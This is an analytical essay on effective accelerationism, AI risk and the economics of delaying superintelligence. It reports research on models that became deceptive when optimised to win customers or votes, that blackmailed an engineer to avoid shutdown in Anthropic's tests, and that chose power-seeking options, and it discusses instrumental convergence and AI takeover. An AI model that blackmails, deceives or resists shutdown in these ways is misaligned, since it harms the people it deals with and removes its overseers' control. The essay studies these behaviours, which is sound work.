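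If energy use kept growing, its waste heat would seriously endanger people long before it boiled the oceans. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause much of the world's wildlife to collapse, and that 12°C could make large areas too hot for mammals, including people. Waste heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases people have emitted. By the paper's formula, if all energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would cause 6°C of warming in about 42 years and 12°C only five years later. If only data centres' energy use grew that fast, 6°C of warming would take about 81 years.

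Solar panels on the Earth would add less heat than nuclear or coal plants, since the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add 30% as much heat as those plants for the same power. But after 60 years of 15% annual growth, energy use would reach the limit of the available sunlight, and in their model a planet covered entirely in such panels would be about 27°C warmer.

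### Slower growth, growth in value and growth in space

Tom Murphy, a physicist at UC San Diego, calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. He meant this to show that the growth of the past few centuries has to end, not as a prediction. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI down sooner, including the price of electricity and a shortage of human writing to train on. The IEA adds slow grid connections, local opposition to data centres and a shortage of memory chips, which it expects to last until at least the end of 2027.

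Growth in energy use will almost certainly slow, but e/acc supporters can't comfortably give that reply, because their slogan is "accelerate or die". Verdon could say that his real goal is persistence, and that a civilisation that overheats its planet wouldn't last. He would then have to accept that more energy is good only up to a point, and that somebody has to decide where that point is.

Economists reply that value can grow even if energy use doesn't. Noah Smith argued against Murphy in an essay on Noahpinion that people could, for instance, spend more of their time in virtual worlds, where new pleasures might use very little energy. He also said that economists don't assume growth will go on forever, since by "long-term" they usually mean a few decades. Murphy thought energy could never become a trivial part of the economy, because someone could then buy all of it and demand any price.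 Smith answered that air is free and nobody has cornered the market in it, since the price would rise as soon as anyone tried.

The American figures since 1973 support Noah Smith so far, but his case is harder to believe over very long periods. If the economy grew by 2% a year for a thousand years and energy use stayed flat, each joule would have to produce about 400 million times as much value as it does now. Smith also expects growth to stop eventually, once people are satisfied or have changed their own desires so that they are. His reply depends on separating prosperity from energy use, so it doesn't help anyone who measures prosperity by energy use.

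Industry could also move to space, as Musk proposes for data centres, and radiate its heat away without warming the Earth. AI suits this better than most industries because its results can travel back as radio signals. If people beamed power down from space and used it here, it would still warm the Earth.

At 15% growth, however, moving to space would allow only 137 more years of growth after the point at which the oceans would have boiled before energy use matched the Sun's full output. The speed of light would end growth at that rate 33 years later. The energy available from the surrounding stars grows with the cube of the distance R that a civilisation has spread. To keep its energy use growing at a rate r, it must push its frontier outwards at a speed of rR/3, which reaches the speed of light, c, when R is 3c/r. That happens 20 light-years from home at 15% growth, and 150 light-years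 from home, some 2,000 years from now, at 2%.

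## Whether competition and optimism would make fast AI safe

The limits set by waste heat and sunlight are decades or centuries away, but people who call e/acc reckless worry about AI that companies may build within a few years. Verdon replies that competition among many AI systems will favour the useful ones and stop any of them from dominating. He also thinks people who keep predicting an AI disaster are helping to cause one.

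### Fisher's theorem

Verdon's argument for keeping variance high relies on a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If "fitness" means a group's growth rate, f, the theorem says that the mean growth rate of a population rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates:

d(mean f)/dt = Var(f)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a population has two equal groups, one growing at a rate of 1 and the other at a rate of 3. The mean growth rate is 2, and each group is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1. The mean growth rate should therefore be rising at a speed of 1.

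We can check this with the replicator equation, which Baez (2021) uses to prove the theorem in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. Each group's share of the population changes at a speed equal to the share multiplied by the difference between the group's growth rate and the mean. The fast group's share rises at ½ × (3 − 2) = ½, and the slow group's share falls at the same speed. The mean growth rate therefore rises at 3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 1, as predicted.

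| Time | Share of the fast group | Mean growth rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.96 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 3.00 | 0.01 |

Selection removes the variety it depends on. By time 3 almost everyone belongs to the fast group, and the mean has almost stopped rising because it can't go above 3. Further improvement needs new variety from somewhere else, such as mutations in animals or new companies in a market. Verdon is right that variety is valuable, but the theorem gives no reason to expect competition to preserve it.

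### One good replicator

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" told Verdon that one good replicator (anything that makes copies of itself) could take nearly everything. The arithmetic supports this claim. If the fast group in the example starts as one member in a million, it reaches 99% of the population after 9.2 units of time. Halfway through that period its share is still only 1%, so anyone watching for a dominant competitor would see little to worry about until quite late.

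Viruses behave like this. Scientists first reported the Omicron variant of the COVID virus in November 2021, and by mid-January it was causing about 99% of American cases.

Verdon's best reply is that the environment keeps changing, so today's winner may be badly suited to tomorrow. He told Manifold that species keep their genetic variety as a hedge against such changes. Fisher's theorem leaves out these changes because, as *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) explains, Fisher counted only the change in fitness due to selection and treated the effects of a changing environment separately. Omicron soon split into new variants, and the Earth still has millions of species after more than three billion years of competition.

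But many of those species survive because their competitors are specialists. A polar bear, for example, can't take over the Sahara. Humans are much more adaptable, and we and our livestock now make up about 95% of the mass of all mammals, even though the climate changed a great deal while we were spreading. An AI that could do most intellectual work would be more like a human than a polar bear. It could also copy itself in minutes, while a new competitor might need years to raise money and build a data centre. Verdon's reply works only if new variety arrives before the leader has taken most of the chips and electricity.

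### What competition rewards

Fisher's theorem is about growth, and a fast-growing group may be bad for everybody else, or even for growth itself. Baez points out that the simple version of the theorem holds only in special cases, such as when each group's growth rate is constant. In a market, one company's growth often depends on what the others do.

Suppose careless AI companies always grow faster than careful ones, but their accidents drive customers away from the whole industry. Let careful companies grow at a rate of 3 − 4q and careless ones at 4 − 4q, where q is the careless companies' share of the market. That share rises because careless companies always grow faster by 1. The mean growth rate is 3 − 3q, which falls from 3 when every company is careful to 0 when every company is careless. When q is ½, the variance in growth rates is ¼, so selection alone would raise the mean at a rate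 of ¼. The increase in accidents lowers it at a rate of 1, so the mean falls at a rate of ¾.

Baez proves a more general theorem, in which variance determines how fast the mix of groups changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. This supports Verdon's claim that variety makes a society adapt quickly, but not the further claim that people will like the result.

Competition can already make AI models behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became less honest as they improved at all three tasks.

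| Task | Gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Attracting attention online | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Verdon, who supports legal liability for harm done by AI, could fairly object that real customers return bad products and sue companies that lie to them. But somebody has to impose liability laws on the competitors and enforce them in court. If competition needs such laws to be safe, the case for leaving AI to the market is weaker than its supporters suggest.

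### Verdon's case for diffusion

Verdon wants to prevent domination by spreading AI so widely that nobody has a large lead. He dislikes comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which can only destroy, because AI can also repair whatever another AI attacks. He told Manifold that if someone uses AI to break into computers or design a virus, the answer is better AI for the defenders.

He also thinks a spread-out system survives damage better, because if one part fails or falls under bad leadership, the others can outgrow it. He trusts governments less than companies with AI, partly because badly run companies tend to go bankrupt and governments rarely do. He believes capitalism turns selfishness into "emergent altruism", because even a greedy company has to offer its customers something they want.

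Markets have often worked this way, and Verdon is right to fear a single authority with no competitors. Buterin worried that a small lead might grow into an enormous one, which would defeat diffusion. Another problem would remain even if every company and country had equally good AI.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. People influence the economy, governments and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems can't function without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

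In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies therefore need people to make their products and to buy them. If AI does the work more cheaply, the wages stop, and people have less money to spend and less influence over what companies make. Verdon's "emergent altruism" then benefits whoever still has something to offer, which may be the owners of AI systems or the systems themselves.

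This result can come about even if no company wants it. A business that insists on human approval for every decision will lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human staff but have few such obligations for software. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers need AI sooner. Spreading AI more evenly among competitors would not reduce these pressures and might strengthen them.

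Governments would also have less reason to listen to their people if they were funded by taxes from AI companies and defended by machines. They have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so even dictators have had reasons to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

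Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may still be rich, perhaps from shares or government payments, but they have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI businesses can pay more for land and energy. The economy could be growing quickly in either case, with much of its output being the "ghost GDP" that Lu Zhoulai described. Rising pay might hide the danger at first. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every job.

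### Replies to gradual disempowerment

E/acc's most useful reply is that people could own the machines. Verdon wants everyone to have a personal AI, and someone whose AI earned money would not need a wage. A personal AI on a home computer might not earn much competing with data centres, though, so people would probably need a share of those too. Norway did something similar with its oil, putting the state's revenue into a fund that invests for future generations. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and several oil states without stable democracy have used the money to avoid answering to their citizens. Sharing AI's profits this way also requires the kind of collective decision e/acc supporters usually distrust.

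Another objection is that gradual disempowerment might never get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of it for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. People losing their jobs and influence might well interrupt that progress by striking, blocking data centres or electing politicians who promised to stop it. The American elections of 2026 make this easy to imagine. This objection is awkward for e/acc supporters to use, however, because the interruption would come from the political resistance they are trying to defeat.

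Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose influence but don't give a probability. Their argument is weakest on timing, since voters will keep real power for as long as elections work and could use it early. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss. Competition isn't such a plan, because in their account it drives the loss.

### Can fear of AI cause a disaster?

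Verdon also answers the charge of recklessness by arguing that expecting disaster is a form of hyperstition, a belief that helps make itself come true. He tells worried people that an AI catastrophe becomes much less likely if they stop thinking about it. He told Manifold that a car goes where the driver is looking, and that scientists obsessed with terrible viruses may end up making one and letting it escape.

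He also blames AI's critics for the race they complain about. He says they described human-level AI so vividly that company leaders realised how valuable it would be and hired frightened researchers to help build it. OpenAI's history lends this some support. Its founders started the company in 2015 partly because they worried about what Google might do with AI, and their work then pushed Google to move faster.

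But whether a fear is self-fulfilling depends on how people respond, and a warning can lead them to prevent what it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. If everyone had stopped thinking about the problem, the gases would have gone on destroying ozone.

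Hyperstition takes a more literal form in language models, and researchers can test for it. A model learns by predicting text, and much of the text about AI describes machines that lie or rebel. When a company tells the model that it is an AI, the model may predict that it should behave like those machines.

### Training models on stories of bad behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI. For two more, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed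 AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, inspired by the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers asked for, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option in each situation would help an AI achieve almost any goal, for example by letting it gain resources or avoid being shut down.

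The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. The invented documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second. The last column gives results for the first set of situations after the models had been further trained to act as assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Covered situations | Other situations | After assistant training |
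|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% | 9% |

These results support part of Verdon's claim. Text about AI affects how a model behaves, and ordinary discussion of AI seems to make that behaviour worse. But adding more stories of misbehaviour had a small effect, and none in situations the stories didn't cover. After assistant training, the model trained on those stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

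A model given the bad examples only at the very end of its initial training behaved much worse. It chose the bad option 74% of the time in the covered situations, and 43% of the time even after assistant training. A company would therefore have good reason to be careful about the data it uses at the end of initial training.

Verdon's advice to stop thinking about disaster is closest to removing the discussion of AI, which helped much less than adding good examples. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful, explains why it shouldn't and then acts well. Writing them requires thinking in detail about how AI could go wrong, and the researchers took the situations in them from the writings of people who worry about that.

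The models were far weaker than current commercial ones, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Companies now rely on it heavily, and it could change a model's behaviour in ways that earlier training on text would not prevent.

### Teaching Claude why

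Anthropic has tested the same idea on its own commercial models. In *Agentic misalignment*, researchers gave models fictional jobs and deliberately left them no ethical way to achieve their goals. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with little practice at behaving well while using software tools on its own. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which is one piece of evidence for this explanation.

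Training the model on examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar situations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size.

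In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI characters who behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had found that fiction worked poorly on their small models, so it isn't yet clear when stories help.

Verdon can reasonably take these results as a reason to publish more hopeful and realistic stories about AI, but they don't support ignoring the danger. Anthropic found the blackmail because its researchers had imagined that a model might do this and built a test for it. They also had to check whether a model that scored well on such tests behaved well elsewhere. After training on similar tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often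 than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect better text in a model's earlier training to stop it from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating. El and Zou's models became more deceptive because deception helped them win. A more optimistic public debate would leave that reward in place, and somebody would still have to find and remove it.

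## What delay costs and what haste risks

Finding and removing faults of this kind takes time, and people disagree about how much time the world can spare. Concern for the many people a larger civilisation could support is part of why Verdon wants to hurry, and it is also why many of his opponents want to slow down.

### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated the loss from delaying space settlement. Most starlight goes unused, wasting free energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. The e/acc *Notes* of 2022 praised faster entropy production, whereas Bostrom counts it as a loss unless it improves someone's life.

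Our group of galaxies, the Virgo Supercluster, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If a life lasts about a century, or three billion seconds, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers around the stars ran simulated minds instead, Bostrom's figure rises to 10²⁹ lives a second.

These are lives that would never begin, not deaths. Bostrom assumes in his calculation that it is a loss when a happy person never exists, but not everyone agrees.

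### Ten million years for one percentage point

Such a loss sounds like an overwhelming argument for acceleration. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses a tiny part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future will last T years if things go well, and each year is as valuable as the next. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of it. An extra extinction risk of Δp loses, on average, a fraction Δp. The two losses are equal when

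d = Δp × T

If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. This holds whether each second of delay loses ten trillion lives or 10²⁹, because the number cancels out. A 50-year pause would use up one part in 20 million of that future, so it would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than one in 20 million.

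Verdon's duty to future people is therefore a reason for caution, unless going fast makes extinction less likely. He thinks it does, since he expects slow civilisations to die out. Bostrom's formula can't settle this disagreement about what is dangerous.

The result changes completely if lives count for less the later they come. With a discount of 1% a year, the whole future is worth only 100 years at today's value, so avoiding a percentage point of risk justifies about one year of delay. But the same discount makes one person today worth about 16,000 people in the year 3000, which is hard to defend.

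Shulman and Thornley raise a more practical objection in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They point out that the argument from the far future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They still want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports that.

### Sixteen months for one percentage point

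The case for speed is much stronger if we count only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from illness and ageing. Andreessen had these people in mind when he called slowing AI a form of murder.

Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. In a world of 8.2 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, as many as now occur in 16 months. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore accept a delay of up to 16 months to remove one percentage point of risk. That limit rises to ten million years if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

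Even 16 months is probably too short, since new treatments need trials and factories. Some deaths could also be prevented more cheaply without AI. Cleaner stoves, for instance, could save many of the people household smoke now kills.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed. He develops the point at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

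The paper starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligent medicine, everyone might face only the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

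This is true for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is of little use because few people who want a pause want it to be permanent. Similarly, a patient considering an operation that kills 97% of patients would ask whether the surgeon might improve by next year.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, the risk from launching superintelligence falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long a wait would maximise life expectancy.

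| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If launching today carries a 50% risk of death for each person, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, then after a year it is 45%. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.975 × 0.55, or 54%. Waiting remains worthwhile for 9.4 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 19% and the chance of surviving both has risen to 64%.

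Waiting gains almost nothing if safety research makes very little progress, and only a short wait is needed if progress is very fast. The longest waits make sense in between, when the risk starts high and falls slowly. Caring less about distant years also lengthens the wait, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

But the 2.5% annual death rate makes these waits too short. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years. The actual rate is less than 0.8% (62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people), since most people are young and will die decades from now. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years. If the risk is 5%, launching at once is still best.

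In Bostrom's later models, the best time to pause is after the system is built but before it is deployed, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so a month of waiting then is worth more than a month now. In eight scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause at that stage ranged from under four months to just over four years. In some scenarios, it was even worth building the system faster to start studying it sooner.

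Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* and noted that slowing down might make sense at the very end but would be risky (Clark, 2026).

The late pause assumes that researchers can study the system safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, and that developers will be willing to stop just when they are close to succeeding. Bostrom accepts that safety tests are worth little if the people in charge won't act on the results.

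Other ways to save lives would also favour waiting. Bostrom thinks that if ordinary medicine were clearly about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. Less capable AI might help find such treatments.

### Who takes the risk

An 85-year-old with cancer has more reason to want advanced AI soon than a healthy child does. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would make the best launch date earlier.

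In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the paper ignores future generations, even though many living people care about them. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

Someone who is dying could answer that they never consented to a delay either. The comparison with surgery is still weak, because a patient who agrees to an operation doesn't risk anyone else's life. Bostrom does not claim to have found the right policy. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

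### How much risk is wealth worth?

E/acc supporters usually promise abundance more than long life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer.

In Jones's first example, AI makes consumption (what people buy and use) grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so running it is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their yearly consumption. When that multiple reaches ten, the loss equals the gain and they should stop.

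When that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, then

v = 6 + ln c

This reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years of growth and a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, then

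v = 7c − 1

This reaches 10 when they are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a loss of 0.12 and a gain of 0.10, so nobody should start.

Jones then considers a single risk, taken once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
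|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the first row unappealing, and economists usually assume that extra money loses its value faster than it does there. In the other two rows, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because money can improve a person's life only up to a limit. Longer lives are worth far more risk. The case for haste therefore depends mostly on medicine, and a civilisation that captured more of the Sun's energy without living longer would have little to justify the danger. Very poor people are an exception, since extra income changes their lives most and they could reasonably accept more risk to get it.

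Like Bostrom's 97%, these limits come from comparing AI now with no AI at all. Tom Houlden extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include growth from other sources and the option of pausing for safety research, and both additions weakened the case for accepting a high risk. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, but most people would think extinction worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild.

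### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Spending money might provide some of the safety that a delay would. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from this valuation to estimate how much the United States should spend on making AI safer.

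Jones's main example assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next decade. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with other assumptions, and the average best amount was 8.1%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit COVID, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

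In a third of the simulations, though, the right amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The figures depend on a guess about how much spending reduces the risk, and nobody has tested that guess at anything like this scale. But they don't count future generations. Including just one as large as today's population raises the main estimate to 29.5%.

Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount to spend on AI safety research is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). Even 1% of American output would be more than $310 billion a year. Companies racing each other have little reason to spend that much on their own, so Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for the research.

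### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and several match Verdon's fears. The most obvious is that careless developers would keep working while careful ones stopped. A government might also exempt its armed forces, which would move the most advanced work into secret military projects. Chips would keep improving during the pause. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a developer who resumed after six years could buy eight times as much for the same money, and might make a sudden leap that nobody was prepared for.

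Other disasters could strike during the wait. Verdon's example is an asteroid, but Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe at about one in a million per century, so ten more years of exposure add very little risk. Engineered diseases are a much better reason to hurry, because Ord puts their risk at one in 30 this century and a safe superintelligence could help to stop them. However, the danger from engineered diseases could grow if the superintelligence were unsafe, or safe but in the wrong hands, because it could help to create them.

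The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Jones cites, suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might get it through this period sooner. That helps with dangers that build up year by year, such as nuclear war, but not if the main danger comes from one step, such as launching a superintelligence, because hurrying towards that step leaves less time to prepare.

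A temporary pause might also become permanent. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and no president ordered an end to the ban until 2025. But pauses can also be short. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met the following year to work out safety rules, and most of the research soon resumed. Their example is encouraging, but it is only loosely comparable to AI because they were a small group who knew one another and had little money at stake.

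The hardest problem with a pause is that the power needed to enforce it could lead to a permanent tyranny, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. If a worldwide ban cut the risk from AI from 10% to 7% but created a 4% chance of a world government that nobody could ever remove, it would do more harm than good. Neither Verdon nor Bostrom gives a figure for this danger, and it varies with the kind of pause. If the leading company used up its lead on safety work, nobody would need new powers, but leads now last only a few months. A short halt agreed between the United States and China, with inspectors checking that the largest data centres were idle, would last longer than that and would need much less policing than a permanent global ban.

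### What would change the answer

Delaying AI by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance of losing what one cares about during that year. For people alive now, that chance is the annual death rate, about 0.76%. For humanity's long future, it is the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, which is a little under 0.1% by Ord's estimates. The table shows how much of the risk from AI a year's delay must remove to be worthwhile.

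| Risk from AI today | For people alive now | For humanity's long future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% of it | 10% of it |
| 10% | 7% of it | 0.9% of it |
| 50% | 0.8% of it | 0.1% of it |

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used similar reasoning and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. Binder also warned that selfish developers should be willing to take larger risks, and that better safety techniques might then lead them to deploy an AGI they would otherwise not have deployed.

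In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk is 10%, someone who cares about the long future should wait even if safety research makes very slow progress. For someone who cares only about people alive now, the choice is close and depends on how quickly delay reduces the risk. They should launch at once if a year's delay removes 5% of the risk, but wait about four years, the delay Buterin favours, if it removes 10%. Both rates are guesses, which Bostrom uses in his scenarios for the years before AGI arrives.

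## How an energy-maximising ruler would use resources

Estimates of AI risk give the probability that people will lose control. They don't cover what an agent that took over the world would do next, which depends on its goals. Suppose it interpreted e/acc's objective literally and wanted energy use to grow as an end in itself.

This scenario is an inference from the stated goals of e/acc's founders, none of whom has proposed it. It goes against their politics, since Verdon fears a singleton more than almost anything else. But a ruler could still pursue those goals even if the founders objected.

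An AI might get the goal of maximising energy use from its makers, even if no one mentioned e/acc. One of Musk's pay awards already depends on 100 terawatts of computing in space, and a company with a target like that might pass it on to the AI that runs its factories. A small group of people who believe in the goal might also use AI to seize power, telling themselves that a singleton was the quickest way up the Kardashev scale. There might also be no ruler, only competitors that each had to keep growing to survive.

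### Why most goals call for energy

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals. An AI that wants to win at chess will play better with more computers. It can't win if someone switches it off, and it will stop trying if someone changes its goal. So it has reasons to acquire computers and electricity and to protect itself from interference, even though its designers only wanted it to play chess well. Bostrom later named this pattern instrumental convergence.

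In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) assume that nearly all goals a civilisation might have benefit from more resources. For example, a civilisation needs matter and energy to support happy minds if it values happiness, or to process and store information if it values knowledge.

The argument applies best to an agent that pursues its goal consistently and is strong enough to take what it wants. A weaker agent often does better by trading, as most people do when they need electricity. Some goals can also be satisfied, and Sandberg and colleagues mention civilisations that might stay at home because they want only a limited amount of something and can eventually get it there.

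A ruler whose terminal goal is energy use has no such stopping point, because it gains as much from the last joule it uses as from the first. Omohundro expected AI systems to use resources efficiently, because waste leaves less for their goals, but this ruler would have no reason to do so.

E/acc's founders have named several things to increase, and a ruler's plans for the Sun would depend on which of them it took literally.

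| What the ruler maximises | Closest statement from e/acc | What it would do with the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Turn free energy into entropy faster (2022) | Drop it into a black hole |
| Power captured | Climb the "Kardashev gradient" | Surround it with collectors |
| Computation | Total intelligence is "the ultimate good" (2026) | Seize it early, and perhaps save it for later |
| Persistence | Extend civilisation's "coherence time" (2026) | Ration it |

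### Entropy and black holes

A ruler that read *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as calling for as much entropy as possible would have little use for life, because black holes produce far more entropy than living things do.

From the outside, a black hole shows little except its mass, electric charge and spin, so an enormous number of microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, give the entropy of one that isn't spinning as

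S = 4πkGM² / ħc

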